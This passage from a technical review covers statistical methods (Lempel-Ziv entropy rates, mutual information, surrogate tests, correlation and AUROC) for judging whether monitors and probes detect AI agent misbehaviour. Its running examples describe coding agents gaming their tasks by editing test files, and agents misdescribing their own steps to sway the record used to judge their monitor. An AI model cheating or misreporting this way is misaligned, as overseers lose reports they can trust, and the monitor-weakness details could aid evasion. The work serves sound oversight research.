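Here k is the number of possible symbols and h is the entropy rate in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If h is in bits, log₂ k replaces ln k. For the agent that cheats in bursts, the effective length is only 16 for 1,000 labels and 160 for 10,000. An evaluator can't work out the effective length from the length of the log alone, because it also depends on the entropy rate, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

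Lesne and colleagues tested four estimators on a chaotic equation and on random two-state sequences, averaging over 100 sequences of 1,000 symbols at each of 500 settings. The 1976 parsing rule was the most accurate at low entropy but tended to underestimate high entropy. Taking the difference between the entropies of blocks of neighbouring lengths worked best at high entropy. The incremental rule always overestimated, and they advise against it. They recommend using a rough initial entropy estimate to choose the method.

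That advice is hard to follow when estimating a mutual information rate. Labels of a rare behaviour have low entropy and a noisy score paired with them has high entropy, so the best method for one sequence may be the wrong one for the other. Using a different method for each would make the separate estimates more accurate but lose any cancellation between their errors.

The joint sequence also needs more data because its alphabet is larger. By Lesne and colleagues' criterion, a block length of n is usable only if N h is at least n kⁿ ln k, where N is the sequence length, h is the entropy rate in nats per symbol and k is the number of distinct symbols. This allows blocks of up to 7 symbols for 1,000 fair coin flips, but only 2 for a sequence of the same length with 8 equally likely symbols, such as four score bands paired with a yes/no label.

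Lempel-Ziv parsing doesn't require choosing a block length, but it can still underestimate entropy when the alphabet is large. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 500,000 symbols drawn at random from 28,256 equally likely ones. The Lempel-Ziv estimate was only 55% to 80% of the true entropy of 14.8 bits per symbol. A plug-in estimate from the same number of draws should fall short by only about 0.04 bits. An alphabet this large would be extreme for a monitor's scores, but an evaluator could easily reach that size by combining several finely divided scores.

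Aragón-Pérez and colleagues are more positive about small alphabets, reporting that for simple simulated sources the estimate is almost indistinguishable from the true entropy rate above 1,000 symbols. However, they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the truth, which removes any constant error. Their plots are therefore good evidence that Lempel-Ziv estimates can correctly rank sequences from the same kind of source. Calculating a mutual information rate also requires the entropy rates themselves to be accurate, because it involves subtracting one from another.

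### The stock-market comparison

Fiedor's study of share prices is the most direct comparison between a Lempel-Ziv mutual information rate and correlation. The low correlations between the two methods' centrality scores for 15 Warsaw companies came from sparse networks, which keep only enough links to connect all the companies. In denser networks, the correlations were −0.14 when price changes were sorted into 4 bands and 0.36 with 10 bands. Fiedor repeated the analysis on ten years of data from 91 New York Stock Exchange companies, and all four correlations were between 0 and 0.05.

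Disagreement alone doesn't favour either method, since an estimate made of pure noise would also disagree with correlation.

The calculation for coin flips extends to Fiedor's estimator and gives an idea of how much noise to expect. If two companies' daily price changes are independent of each other and of their own past, their true mutual information rate is zero. With 1,000 days of data, the estimate would be about 0.36 bits per day with 4 bands and 0.9 bits with 10. Two companies whose price changes are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 really share only 0.21 bits. With 500 days, the minimum that Fiedor recommends, the false value for 4 bands is 0.37 bits, almost the same as with 1,000.

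An error that was the same for every pair of companies would not change their ranking. But with 10 bands, the joint sequence has 100 possible pairs of bands, and its average match length would be only 1.95, including the extra symbol that the definition adds. Most matches would be a single day long, so the estimate could hardly detect patterns over time, which are the reason for using a rate. Fiedor recommends keeping the number of bands well below the square root of the sample size, which is about 32 here. Although 10 bands satisfy this rule, the joint sequence breaks it because its 100 possible pairs act as 100 bands.

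The centrality scores point to the same problem. In the sparse 10-band network, every company's score is close to 1/15, an equal share. A network of this kind always has some companies at the ends of branches and others in the middle, and scores in the other two sparse networks range from about 0.025 to 0.2. The 10-band estimates probably no longer distinguished one pair of companies from another, although an error in computing the scores could have the same effect. The 4-band network has a clear structure, but Fiedor did not check whether independent series would produce one too.

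### What chance alone produces

The simplest case for such a check is the plug-in estimate of ordinary mutual information, which is also biased. *L²M* (2025), a study of long-range dependence in text, explains that the plug-in estimator underestimates entropies, especially the joint entropy because the joint variable has the most possible values, and so overestimates mutual information. For words far apart in a text, the estimate therefore levels off when it should keep falling.

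For a table with a score bands and b label values, the average excess when the two are independent is about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 8 score bands, a yes/no label and 500 separate cases, the excess is 7/693 = 0.010 bits. A true correlation of 0.12 between jointly Gaussian variables gives the same amount of information. The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it is much easier to remove with more data than the bias of a match-length estimator. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured the mutual information between distant characters from an alphabet of 93. About a billion samples kept this error well below 0.0001 bits.

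Lempel-Ziv estimates have no formula this simple for the chance level, so an evaluator can measure it with a surrogate test. The evaluator repeatedly breaks the link between scores and labels and reruns the whole estimate. If there were no link, the real value would exceed all of 99 surrogate values only 1% of the time. The test is valid only if the surrogates resemble the real data in everything except the link.

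Shuffling the scores into random order breaks any link between scores and labels, but it also destroys any pattern within the scores. Suppose that a flag and a label are each on half the time, and that each switches in a random 5% of steps, independently of the other. Both stay on or off for long stretches, some of which will overlap by chance. In a long log, the estimated same-step mutual information is on average about 9.5 times as large as in shuffled data. A shuffle test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about half the time. Lempel-Ziv estimates from shuffled data also have the wrong bias, because the bias depends on the entropy rate of the scores, which shuffling raises.

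A circular shift avoids both problems. The evaluator moves the whole score sequence along by a random number of steps and wraps the end round to the beginning. Every stretch of scores stays intact except at the join, but the scores no longer line up with their labels. The shift has to be longer than any plausible delay between score and behaviour. The method assumes that the log is roughly stationary. If high scores and cheating both become more common towards the end of a run, shifting breaks that shared trend too, and the test may detect only the trend. Runs of a few steps have too few possible shifts, so for these it's better to swap whole score sequences between runs on the same task.

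Surrogates can also be used to correct an estimate. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues do this for transfer entropy by scrambling the past of one sequence many times and comparing the real result with the average of the scrambled results. They say the surrogates reproduce the bias of the real estimate. This is plausible when the dependence is weak, but strong dependence changes the joint entropy rate and therefore the bias in estimating it. For the late copy of coin flips with a window of 1,000, the estimated mutual information rate is 0.80 bits and the surrogate average is 0.075. Subtracting the surrogate average gives 0.72, which is further from the true value of 1 bit. A surrogate test is therefore more reliable for showing that dependence exists than for measuring how strong it is.

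Von Wegner and colleagues used surrogates differently, to find out which kinds of structure a measure detects. They generated artificial sequences that matched the brain recordings only in how often each pattern followed each of the others. Lempel-Ziv complexity was almost the same for the real and artificial sequences, but a measure of slow fluctuations differed clearly. The recordings thus contained slow changes that Lempel-Ziv parsing did not detect, apparently because it relies on exact repeats. It might also miss the upward drift of a score over hundreds of steps before an agent cheats, if the score never repeats the same path.

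### When a correlation test detects more

If the relation between score and behaviour is close to linear, a correlation test will detect it more often than a test based on mutual information. With 500 separate cases, 8 score bands, a true linear correlation of 0.12 and a 5% false alarm rate for both tests, the correlation test detects the relation in about three quarters of samples and the mutual information test in about 45%. This is because the correlation test responds to one kind of departure from independence, while the mutual information test responds to seven, six of which contribute only noise here.

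When the relation isn't linear, mutual information needs fewer cases than correlation to detect it. For the score that is extreme in both directions, a correlation test will almost never detect the dependence, however many cases there are, while a mutual information test detects it in a small sample. A Lempel-Ziv estimate allows for even more kinds of dependence, including patterns over many steps, so it needs more data than either test to detect a simple one. An evaluator who runs both the correlation and mutual information tests has two chances of a false alarm and should correct for that.

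### Neural networks and language models as estimators

Machine-learning researchers often estimate mutual information by training a neural network to tell real pairs of values from mismatched ones. The better the network does this, the more information the two variables must share, so its performance gives a lower bound on their mutual information. Such methods can handle whole transcripts or raw activations, which have too many possible values to list in a table.

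McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all lower bounds of this kind. Suppose that a method promises, for any distribution whatever, that its result is below the true mutual information with 99% probability. Then with N independent samples, where N is at least 50, its result will almost always be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

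If a sample of N items contains no repeats, it could have come from an enormous pool of possibilities or from one only somewhat larger than N². The sample looks the same either way, and the smaller pool's entropy is only about 2 ln N nats, so no method can guarantee that the entropy is much higher than that.

The limit matters for whole runs but hardly for a single yes/no label, where the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit. With 100 runs, such a method could certify a lower bound of at most about 20 bits per run. If each run has 1,000 steps and the true rate is 0.05 bits per step, the score and labels share about 50 bits per run, which nobody could certify without further assumptions. One way around the limit is to assume that the process is stationary with a short memory, because each run then provides many nearly independent pieces of evidence.

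The neural estimators also did poorly even when the limit did not prevent an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos tested them on Gaussian data with known mutual information, using batches of 128 samples. When the true value was 4.13 nats, MINE, a popular method, gave 2.57. When it was 106.3 nats, MINE gave 34.6 and contrastive predictive coding, another well-known method, gave 4.85. These were best cases because they had tuned each method's settings using the true value.

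One proposed method estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other, as the Lempel-Ziv method does. One model learns to predict X alone, and another learns to predict X from Y. The estimate is how much better the second model predicts X. This method gave 104.2 nats when the true value was 106.3, though the model had the same mathematical form as the data. On real text, it found 120 bits of shared information between related news articles and −2.4 bits between articles paired at random. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second result gives an idea of the size of the error. Each model's prediction error can only overstate the entropy, so the difference between them can be too high or too low.

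Language models can estimate entropies in this way without any new training. Scheibner and colleagues measured how many bits several models needed on average to encode the next piece of a text, given the preceding text. This code length, an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, so English has dependencies over much longer distances than an estimator based on short blocks can detect. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests the result reflects the text more than the choice of model.

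A language model can predict unseen text well because it has learned from trillions of words. There is no comparable training data for a log of monitor scores and behaviour labels. Like an estimate from a language model, context-tree weighting adds up the bits needed to encode each symbol from its past, but it learns only from the log itself. For a log with a few score bands and several thousand steps, it is probably a better first choice than a neural estimator or Lempel-Ziv parsing.

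## Applying the estimator to AI outputs and monitor scores

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have applied a Lempel-Ziv mutual information rate to AI monitors, but researchers have used most of the components separately. In *Predictability of social interactions*, Xu (2013) estimated Lempel-Ziv entropy rates for pairs of sequences from the phone records of 94 people. The identity of the next person someone met had an entropy rate of about 3.1 bits, and knowing where or when the meetings happened barely lowered it. That reduction is a mutual information rate, so Xu's estimate of the mutual information rate was close to zero.

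Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, came closest to applying the estimator to language models. In 58 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, they measured how much each message reveals about the reply, given what the replier had said before. They used a corrected plug-in estimator instead of Lempel-Ziv parsing, and they did not study a monitor.

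### One score per run or one per step

If a monitor gives each run a single score, an evaluator should use ordinary mutual information. Separate runs are usually independent, and their order in the file means nothing. Estimating a mutual information rate would involve modelling patterns in that order, which would only add error.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses data of this kind. A probe scores each prompt by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during a test. The model answers each of 1,000 prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rates how openly each answer mentions being tested. When the probe reads only the prompt, the three answers share one probe score, so there are at most 1,000 independent cases, not 3,000.

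The mutual information rate can add information when both monitor scores and AI behaviour form sequences. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues run a probe at every token a model generates. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes other monitors that score every reasoning step, conversational turn or tool call and use the score history to decide when to stop the model.

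The behaviour record also has to vary from step to step. If an evaluator copies one verdict per run onto every step, the label sequence is constant within the run, so its entropy rate and the mutual information rate are both zero. When whole runs are labelled, as in the data from Jiang and colleagues, it's better to summarise each run's scores in one or two numbers, such as the maximum and the average, and use ordinary mutual information.

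### Turning text into symbols

Lempel-Ziv methods rely on repeated sequences, and raw text has too few. A language model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which allows 10 billion different pairs of neighbouring tokens. A run of 10,000 tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

The resulting error can be extreme. Suppose that no token ever repeats. Every match length is then 1, and the match-length estimator gives log₂ n bits for the text, where n is the window size. Pairing each token with a label can't shorten the matches any further, so the joint sequence also gets log₂ n bits. The estimated mutual information rate is

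log₂ n + H(Y) − log₂ n = H(Y)

The text would seem to reveal the labels completely, even if the two were unrelated. Real text repeats some tokens, so the error would be smaller, but the estimate would still be too high.

An evaluator therefore has to reduce each step to one of a few symbols. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) uses four: explore (such as reading a file), execute (such as writing a file or running a command), plan and verify. Across 347 runs averaging 8.7 steps, 46.6% of steps were explore, 37.5% execute, 12.6% plan and 3.3% verify. These shares give an entropy of 1.58 bits per step, ignoring any dependence between steps.

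Deng's code would need changes for safety work. It counts editing a test file as executing, just like editing the solution, so the symbols would not show the cheating in the running example. It also relies on the agent to report which steps are planning, so an agent that misdescribed its steps could change the record used to judge its monitor. Deng also applied the code to 2,000 public runs of another coding agent, SWE-agent. Planning never appeared in those runs because SWE-agent has to issue a command at every turn, so entropy rates from the two systems would not be comparable.

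Some differences in order don't matter either. *TraceAegis* (2025), a study of anomaly detection for agents, describes a medical assistant that can consult either orthopaedics or psychiatry first for a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort. Lempel-Ziv parsing counts the two orders as different patterns. *TraceAegis* looks for small units with a stable internal order, and an evaluator could give each unit its own symbol.

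An evaluator can group free-text steps by meaning. Hafez and colleagues converted each message to a numerical representation and sorted these into clusters, using two clusters for conversations of 25 to 149 turns, three for up to 399 turns, and four for longer conversations. Their measure uses three messages at a time, so two clusters give eight possible combinations. A 25-turn conversation provides 24 examples, an average of three per combination.

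If the code for each step depends only on that step and earlier ones, the data processing inequality guarantees that the true mutual information rate between the scores and the full record is at least as high as the true rate for the symbols. An estimate from a short log can still exceed both true rates.

### Cutting scores into bands

Quantile bands, which each hold the same number of scores, are a common choice. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten AI agents that guessed numbers adding up to a hidden target. To limit bias, he sorted their guesses into only two bands and used three as a check.

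Dividing values into bands before estimating mutual information can do more harm than good. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) compared clinical symptoms using eight equal bands. Fewer pairs were significant under mutual information than under either Pearson's or Spearman's correlation. The paper attributes this to information lost in banding. The mutual information test could also have had less power because it is sensitive to many kinds of dependence, most of them absent here.

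Equal bands suit rare behaviours particularly badly. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of steps and a perfect monitor gives those steps its highest scores. With four equal bands, all the cheating falls in the top band, but so does a lot of honest work, and only 4% of the steps in that band are cheating. The mutual information drops from 0.081 bits to

0.081 − 0.25 × 0.242 = 0.020 bits

where 0.242 bits is the uncertainty left within the top band. Banding has discarded three quarters of what the monitor knew. A cut at the 99th percentile would have kept all of it. Uneven bands, for example with cuts at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, are safer. The evaluator should fix the cuts using other runs, because choosing the cuts that give the highest estimate would inflate it.

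### Matching scores to actions in time

A monitor's score and an agent's action can share information simply because the monitor read the agent's command before scoring it. In that case, the shared information may show only that the monitor can recognise, say, an edit to a test file. To find out whether the agent's reasoning or internal state gives advance warning, an evaluator should use the last score from before the command appears.

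Monitors that score every token also need a rule for turning the token scores into one score per step. The average can hide a short spike, while the maximum tends to be higher in longer steps. Some scores already include such a rule. The probe that Jiang and colleagues used averages the eight highest values so far in a turn, so after eight tokens the score can only stay level or rise. Any behaviour that becomes more common later in a turn will therefore seem related to the score.

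Whether a probe works can depend on which tokens it reads. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues tested, a probe at the prompt's last token performed at chance in the middle layers. In the same layers, a probe that averaged over all the prompt's tokens could distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### Joining runs and handling drift

Most agent runs are too short for a Lempel-Ziv estimate, so an evaluator has to pool them. Joining them end to end creates phrases that span two runs and that no agent produced. It's better to end the current phrase at the end of each run but keep the dictionary of earlier phrases. If the estimator uses match lengths, the evaluator can let a match come from any earlier run but not continue across a boundary.

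Pooling also treats different runs as samples of one stationary process. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, joined essays by 18 models on countries, apples, mammals and other topics, and assumed a single stationary source. The estimated entropy rate was about 0.6 bits per word, compared with 0.72 for written American English. At the highest temperature setting, which makes a model's word choices most random, the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true entropy rate. Scharringhausen suggests that one group of models had produced too little text (140,000 words), but the other group's estimate was also negative, with 10.6 million words. Both negative estimates could have arisen because nearly every long block in varied text is unique, so measured block entropy stops growing and the most random text can get the lowest entropy estimates.

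Drift within runs causes false positives. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained simple agents to play two games, with the agents acting at random less often as training went on. They then paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, and tested for transfer entropy at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

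| Method | False positives, social dilemma | False positives, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole sequence | 100% | 99.95% |
| Circular shift | 100% | 98.2% |
| Drop the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Hold training time fixed in the calculation | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Block shuffling worked best because each block was short enough that little drift occurred within it. It still gave 9.8% false positives in a four-learner version of the social dilemma. It was also worse than dropping the early rounds at detecting a real influence that built up slowly, because the shuffled data kept most of the slow change.

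Swapping whole score sequences between runs is better than block shuffling for Lempel-Ziv estimates because it keeps both the order of the scores and the drift, as long as step 30 of one run is comparable to step 30 of another.

### The prompt as a common cause

A harmful request can raise a monitor's score and also make harmful output more likely. The score and the output then share information even if the score carries no information about the output beyond what is in the request.

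Suppose half of all requests are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The model misbehaves in 40% of its answers to harmful requests and never in its answers to harmless ones. Within each kind of request, the flag and the misbehaviour are independent, but across all requests their correlation is 0.40 and their mutual information is 0.13 bits. The flag doesn't help predict which harmful requests the model will comply with, though an evaluator could easily mistake these figures for evidence that the monitor detects misbehaviour.

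Conditional mutual information removes the prompt's contribution. Let T stand for the task or prompt. Then

I(X;Y|T) = H(X|T) + H(Y|T) − H(X,Y|T)

This is the mutual information between score and behaviour among runs with the same prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example it is zero, even if T records only whether the request is harmful. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) applies the same quantity to pairs of responses to one query.

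Conditioning on the task can also increase the information. If on half of the tasks a high score indicates cheating, and on the other half it indicates honest work, score and behaviour can be independent overall but perfectly related within every task.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares the best possible monitor that reads both the prompt and the chain of thought with the best that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy is at most √(2I), where I is the conditional mutual information, in nats, between the chain of thought and the behaviour given the prompt. If I is zero, reading the chain of thought cannot improve accuracy. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, but it could still be zero.

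Estimating conditional information requires several runs per prompt. Anwar and colleagues sample 16 chains of thought for each prompt during training. To estimate the information between reasoning and output, they compare the output's probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability across all 16. Because the average includes the output's own chain, the estimate can't exceed ln 16 (2.77 nats, or 4 bits) before they adjust for output length.

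With 16 runs per prompt, the plug-in estimate of mutual information has a serious upward bias. Even if a yes/no flag and a yes/no label are independent, the estimate for each prompt averages about 1/(2 × 16 × ln 2) = 0.045 bits. Replacing the flag with four score bands raises this to about 0.135 bits. Averaging over a thousand prompts reduces the scatter but not the bias.

An evaluator can measure the chance level by shuffling scores only among runs with the same prompt. This preserves how scores and behaviour each depend on the prompt, but breaks any further link between them. Hafez and colleagues similarly swapped messages only where the preceding message belonged to the same cluster. In simulations with at least 40 exchanges, this gave a false positive rate of about 4.5%, close to the intended 5%. With circular shifts, the rate reached 22% in the shortest records.

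### A design with 200 agent runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a probe's scores track a coding agent's actions. The agent attempts 20 tasks 10 times each, with the same model version, prompt and tools every time. Each run has 50 steps, for a total of 10,000.

1. Sort actions into three types: editing tests, editing the solution and everything else. A fixed rule does this from the file changes alone, without access to the probe's scores.
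2. Take the probe's last score before each action and sort it into four bands, with cuts fixed on earlier runs.
3. Combine score band and action type into one of 4 × 3 = 12 symbols.
4. Estimate the mutual information rate from the sequences of scores, actions and pairs.
5. Within each task, randomly reassign the 10 score sequences among the 10 runs. Keep every sequence whole, so step 1 still lines up with step 1. Repeat the estimate for 999 reassignments.
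6. Count the result as above chance if the real value is among the top 50 of all 1,000.

On average, one run per task keeps its own scores in each reassignment. This makes the test slightly less sensitive, but excluding those cases would make its false positive rate inexact.

Ten thousand steps is little data for 12 symbols. The criterion of Lesne and colleagues would limit an evaluator to blocks of three steps, even if the sequence were close to random. Lempel-Ziv matches can be longer. If the action sequence has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step, the average match is about log₂ 10,000 = 13 steps, so matches that start near the end of a run are often cut short. The evaluator could measure only matches that start in the first 30 steps of each run, so that at least 20 steps remain.

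Context-tree weighting avoids the problem at the end of a run because it looks only backwards, but it has to learn many probabilities. With one step of memory, there are 132 for the pairs, 12 for the scores and 6 for the actions. The estimated mutual information rate would be roughly

(132 − 12 − 6) × 13.3 / 20,000 = 0.076 bits per step

too low. The surrogates have nearly the same bias when the dependence is weak, so the comparison with chance is still useful. The evaluator should choose one estimator for the main test in advance and use the other as a check.

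Two more calculations help interpret the result. One is the same-step mutual information, tested with the same reassignments. The other repeats the rate test but reassigns score sequences among all 200 runs, regardless of task. The identity of the task, one of 20, can provide up to log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits per run, or 0.086 bits per step. A monitor whose scores reflected only the task could therefore appear to share a good deal of information with the actions.

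| Same-step information, reassigned within tasks | Rate, reassigned within tasks | Rate, reassigned across tasks | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | The score tracks actions beyond what the task explains |
| At chance | Above chance | Above chance | The dependence involves a delay or a pattern over several steps |
| Above chance | At chance | Either | The dependence is mostly within a step, and the rate estimate is too noisy to detect it |
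| At chance | At chance | Above chance | Score and actions both reflect the task |
| At chance | At chance | At chance | There is no dependence, or it is too weak to detect |

If only the rate is above chance, the evaluator should first check for a simple delay, using correlations at a range of lags.

Even if a result is above chance within tasks, an event during the run may have caused both the monitor's score and the agent's behaviour. For example, a failed test may make the agent's reasoning sound frustrated, which raises the score, and also lead the agent to edit the tests. The score would then be a real warning sign, but perhaps no better than a count of failed tests. Transfer entropy can show whether scores help predict the agent's next actions beyond what its past actions already predict, and the evaluator could include past test results alongside those actions.

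A result at chance means little unless the evaluator knows how strong a signal the test can detect. The evaluator can check this by planting a signal of known strength, for example by making the score band match the next action in a random 5% of steps, and measuring how often the test finds it. Papadopoulos and Psannis planted links in their unrelated pairs. At one strength, block shuffling detected 82.5% of them in the social dilemma. In simulations by Hafez and colleagues, the chance of detecting a dependence of fixed strength rose from 24% with 40 exchanges to 84% with 250 and 100% with 800. They call a result below their threshold inconclusive rather than low.

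### Compression and information measures on model text

Published work on language-model text mostly measures other kinds of shared information. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) estimates the mutual information between a document and one model's summary of it, then divides the total by the summary's length to get bits per token, but the two texts have no steps in common. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates mutual information between discrete variables, mostly with a plug-in estimator and a bias correction.

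*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) counted repeated strings, which Lempel-Ziv methods also rely on, in sets of 100 texts by four GPT models and in novels of similar length, from about 35,000 to 600,000 characters. In one novel, the longest repeats were nearly 60 characters, far longer than those in a shuffled copy. The relation between string length and entropy was stable in the human texts but shifted with model size in the GPT texts. An estimator's error on human text may therefore not carry over to a model's output, or from one model to another.

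The largest study of this kind is Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked whether models that write in similar ways also make the same mistakes, which matters when one model is supposed to catch another's errors. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared all 703 pairs of models by normalised compression distance:

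NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of texts x and y joined end to end. A low distance means one text helps compress the other.

This differs from the mutual information rate, which pairs the sequences step by step and so would be zero for two independent sequences from the same known source. Two texts written independently in the same style can still compress well together because they reuse the same phrases, even though neither gives information about what the other contains at a particular step.

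Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times and recomputed the distances. They then removed whatever the shuffled distances could predict from the original distances, leaving the part that depends on the order of the text. Larger raw distances were weakly associated with more shared mistakes, but after this correction, larger distances predicted fewer.

Across ten benchmarks, the corrected distance had an average rank correlation of −0.216 with shared wrong answers (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), holding constant the models' ability and how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. With a stronger measure of meaning, the average shrank to −0.106, and the correlation was negative on eight benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on the corrected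 distance had 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability.

Tieman and Markou mainly used PPMd, a compressor that predicts each byte from the bytes before it. The association stayed negative with context-tree weighting but weakened with gzip, which uses Lempel-Ziv matching, and with bzip2. They attribute the weaker association to gzip and bzip2 capturing less of a response's sequential structure. The responses were short single answers, and Tieman and Markou have not yet applied the measure to agents' tool use.

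## Do correlation-based checks understate monitors and probes?

Correlation can make a good monitor look weak, but few published evaluations of AI monitors use it. Most report AUROC, or how many cases a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. These measures avoid correlation's worst problem, its sensitivity to how rare the behaviour is, but they have some of its other limitations.

### How researchers check monitors

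Many probe studies, including one by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, use AUROC as their main measure. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but anyone who deploys a monitor has to choose one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore also reports the share of positive cases a probe catches when it flags 1% of the negative ones. The tests use equal numbers of positive and negative cases so that an imbalance doesn't skew the results. However, neither measure depends on the base rate, and discarding negative cases makes the second one noisier, since with only 100 negatives a 1% false alarm rate is a single case.

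In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's researchers count errors directly. They choose each probe's threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on prompts unrelated to hacking. They then measure the same weighted error on test prompts that differ from the training and validation data. Low false alarm rates also matter in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are working against their developers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a trusted monitor in this setting selects actions or whole runs for audit.

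OpenAI built 13 monitorability evaluations covering 24 environments. Some change the agent's environment in a controlled way and test whether a monitor can identify why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solution paths and test whether the monitor can identify which steps the agent took. The rest test whether it can predict a property of the outcome, such as whether the agent hacked its reward. OpenAI plots the results as g-mean², the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases left unflagged. A monitor that flags at random scores at most 0.25. The flag in the 10,000-step table scores 0.80 × 0.988 = 0.79, compared with a correlation of 0.56. Its g-mean² would be the same at any base rate.

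Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). For five models, on hard problems they had solved correctly, average ratings ranged from 95% to 99.9% of the maximum. The study doesn't compare a monitor with behaviour, so high ratings show that a monitor has readable reasoning to work with, but not that the reasoning predicts behaviour. Emmons and colleagues leave it to other evaluations to cover cases where a model plans a safe response but produces a harmful one.

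Most correlations in this literature relate one behaviour to another or compare whole models. The Qwen Team used a phi coefficient to relate tampering with tests to passing them, and Tieman and Markou compared pairs of models. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report correlations of −0.93 and −0.89 across seven models, between a probe's AUROC and the gain from also using the history of its scores. Part of each correlation results from how the gain is calculated, because it is the AUROC with history minus the AUROC without it. If history brought every model to the same AUROC, the correlation would be exactly −1.

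The complaint that correlation understates monitors therefore applies to few published results. It matters more to an evaluator who runs a quick correlation on a log of scores and labels.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in honest steps, and the same curve shifted up by 3 in cheating steps. The gap between the averages is 3, and the overall variance of the scores is 1 + 9p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of steps in which the agent cheats. At p = 0.01, the formula for a yes/no label gives

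r = 3 × 0.0995 / √1.089 = 0.29

The AUROC is 0.98. The difference between a random cheating score and a random honest one follows a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, which is above zero 98% of the time. If the evaluator sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of honest steps, it catches 75% of cheating steps. Neither figure depends on how often the agent cheats, but several other measures do:

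| Steps with cheating | Correlation | Share of label uncertainty removed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 76% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 73% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.29 | 63% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 53% | 7% |

The monitor separates cheating from honest work equally well in every row. At a 1% base rate, the best straight-line fit explains only 8% of the label's variance, but the score removes 63% of the uncertainty about the label (0.051 of 0.081 bits). A straight line fits badly because the chance of cheating stays near zero over most of the range and then climbs steeply, from 4% at a score of 2 to 48% at 3 and 95% at 4. The scores for honest work and for cheating both follow ordinary bell curves, so correlation can understate a monitor even without the unusual patterns in the earlier examples.

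Giving cheating and honest steps equal total weight before computing the correlation restores the value of 0.83. Reporting AUROC is even simpler. But neither shows that more than half of this monitor's alarms are false at a 1% base rate (last column). An evaluator deciding whether to stop an agent after each alarm also needs to know the share of alarms that are false.

In a real example, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Linear Probes*) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and tested them on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic. Their linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others, so two thirds of its alarms were false. They attribute this mainly to the datasets defining harm differently. If so, some of the false alarms reflect disagreements about labels.

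Rare behaviour also makes probes harder to train, so a probe may perform poorly because it had too few examples, even if the activations contain plenty of information. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on 1 to 10 positive examples. Using 1,750 negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 on average. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage disappeared.

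### Linear probes and linear checks

A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's activations, whereas a correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line relates that score to the label. The first kind of linearity doesn't imply the second, so a linear probe's score can correlate poorly with behaviour even when the score determines that behaviour. A score from a nonlinear probe can also correlate well with behaviour.

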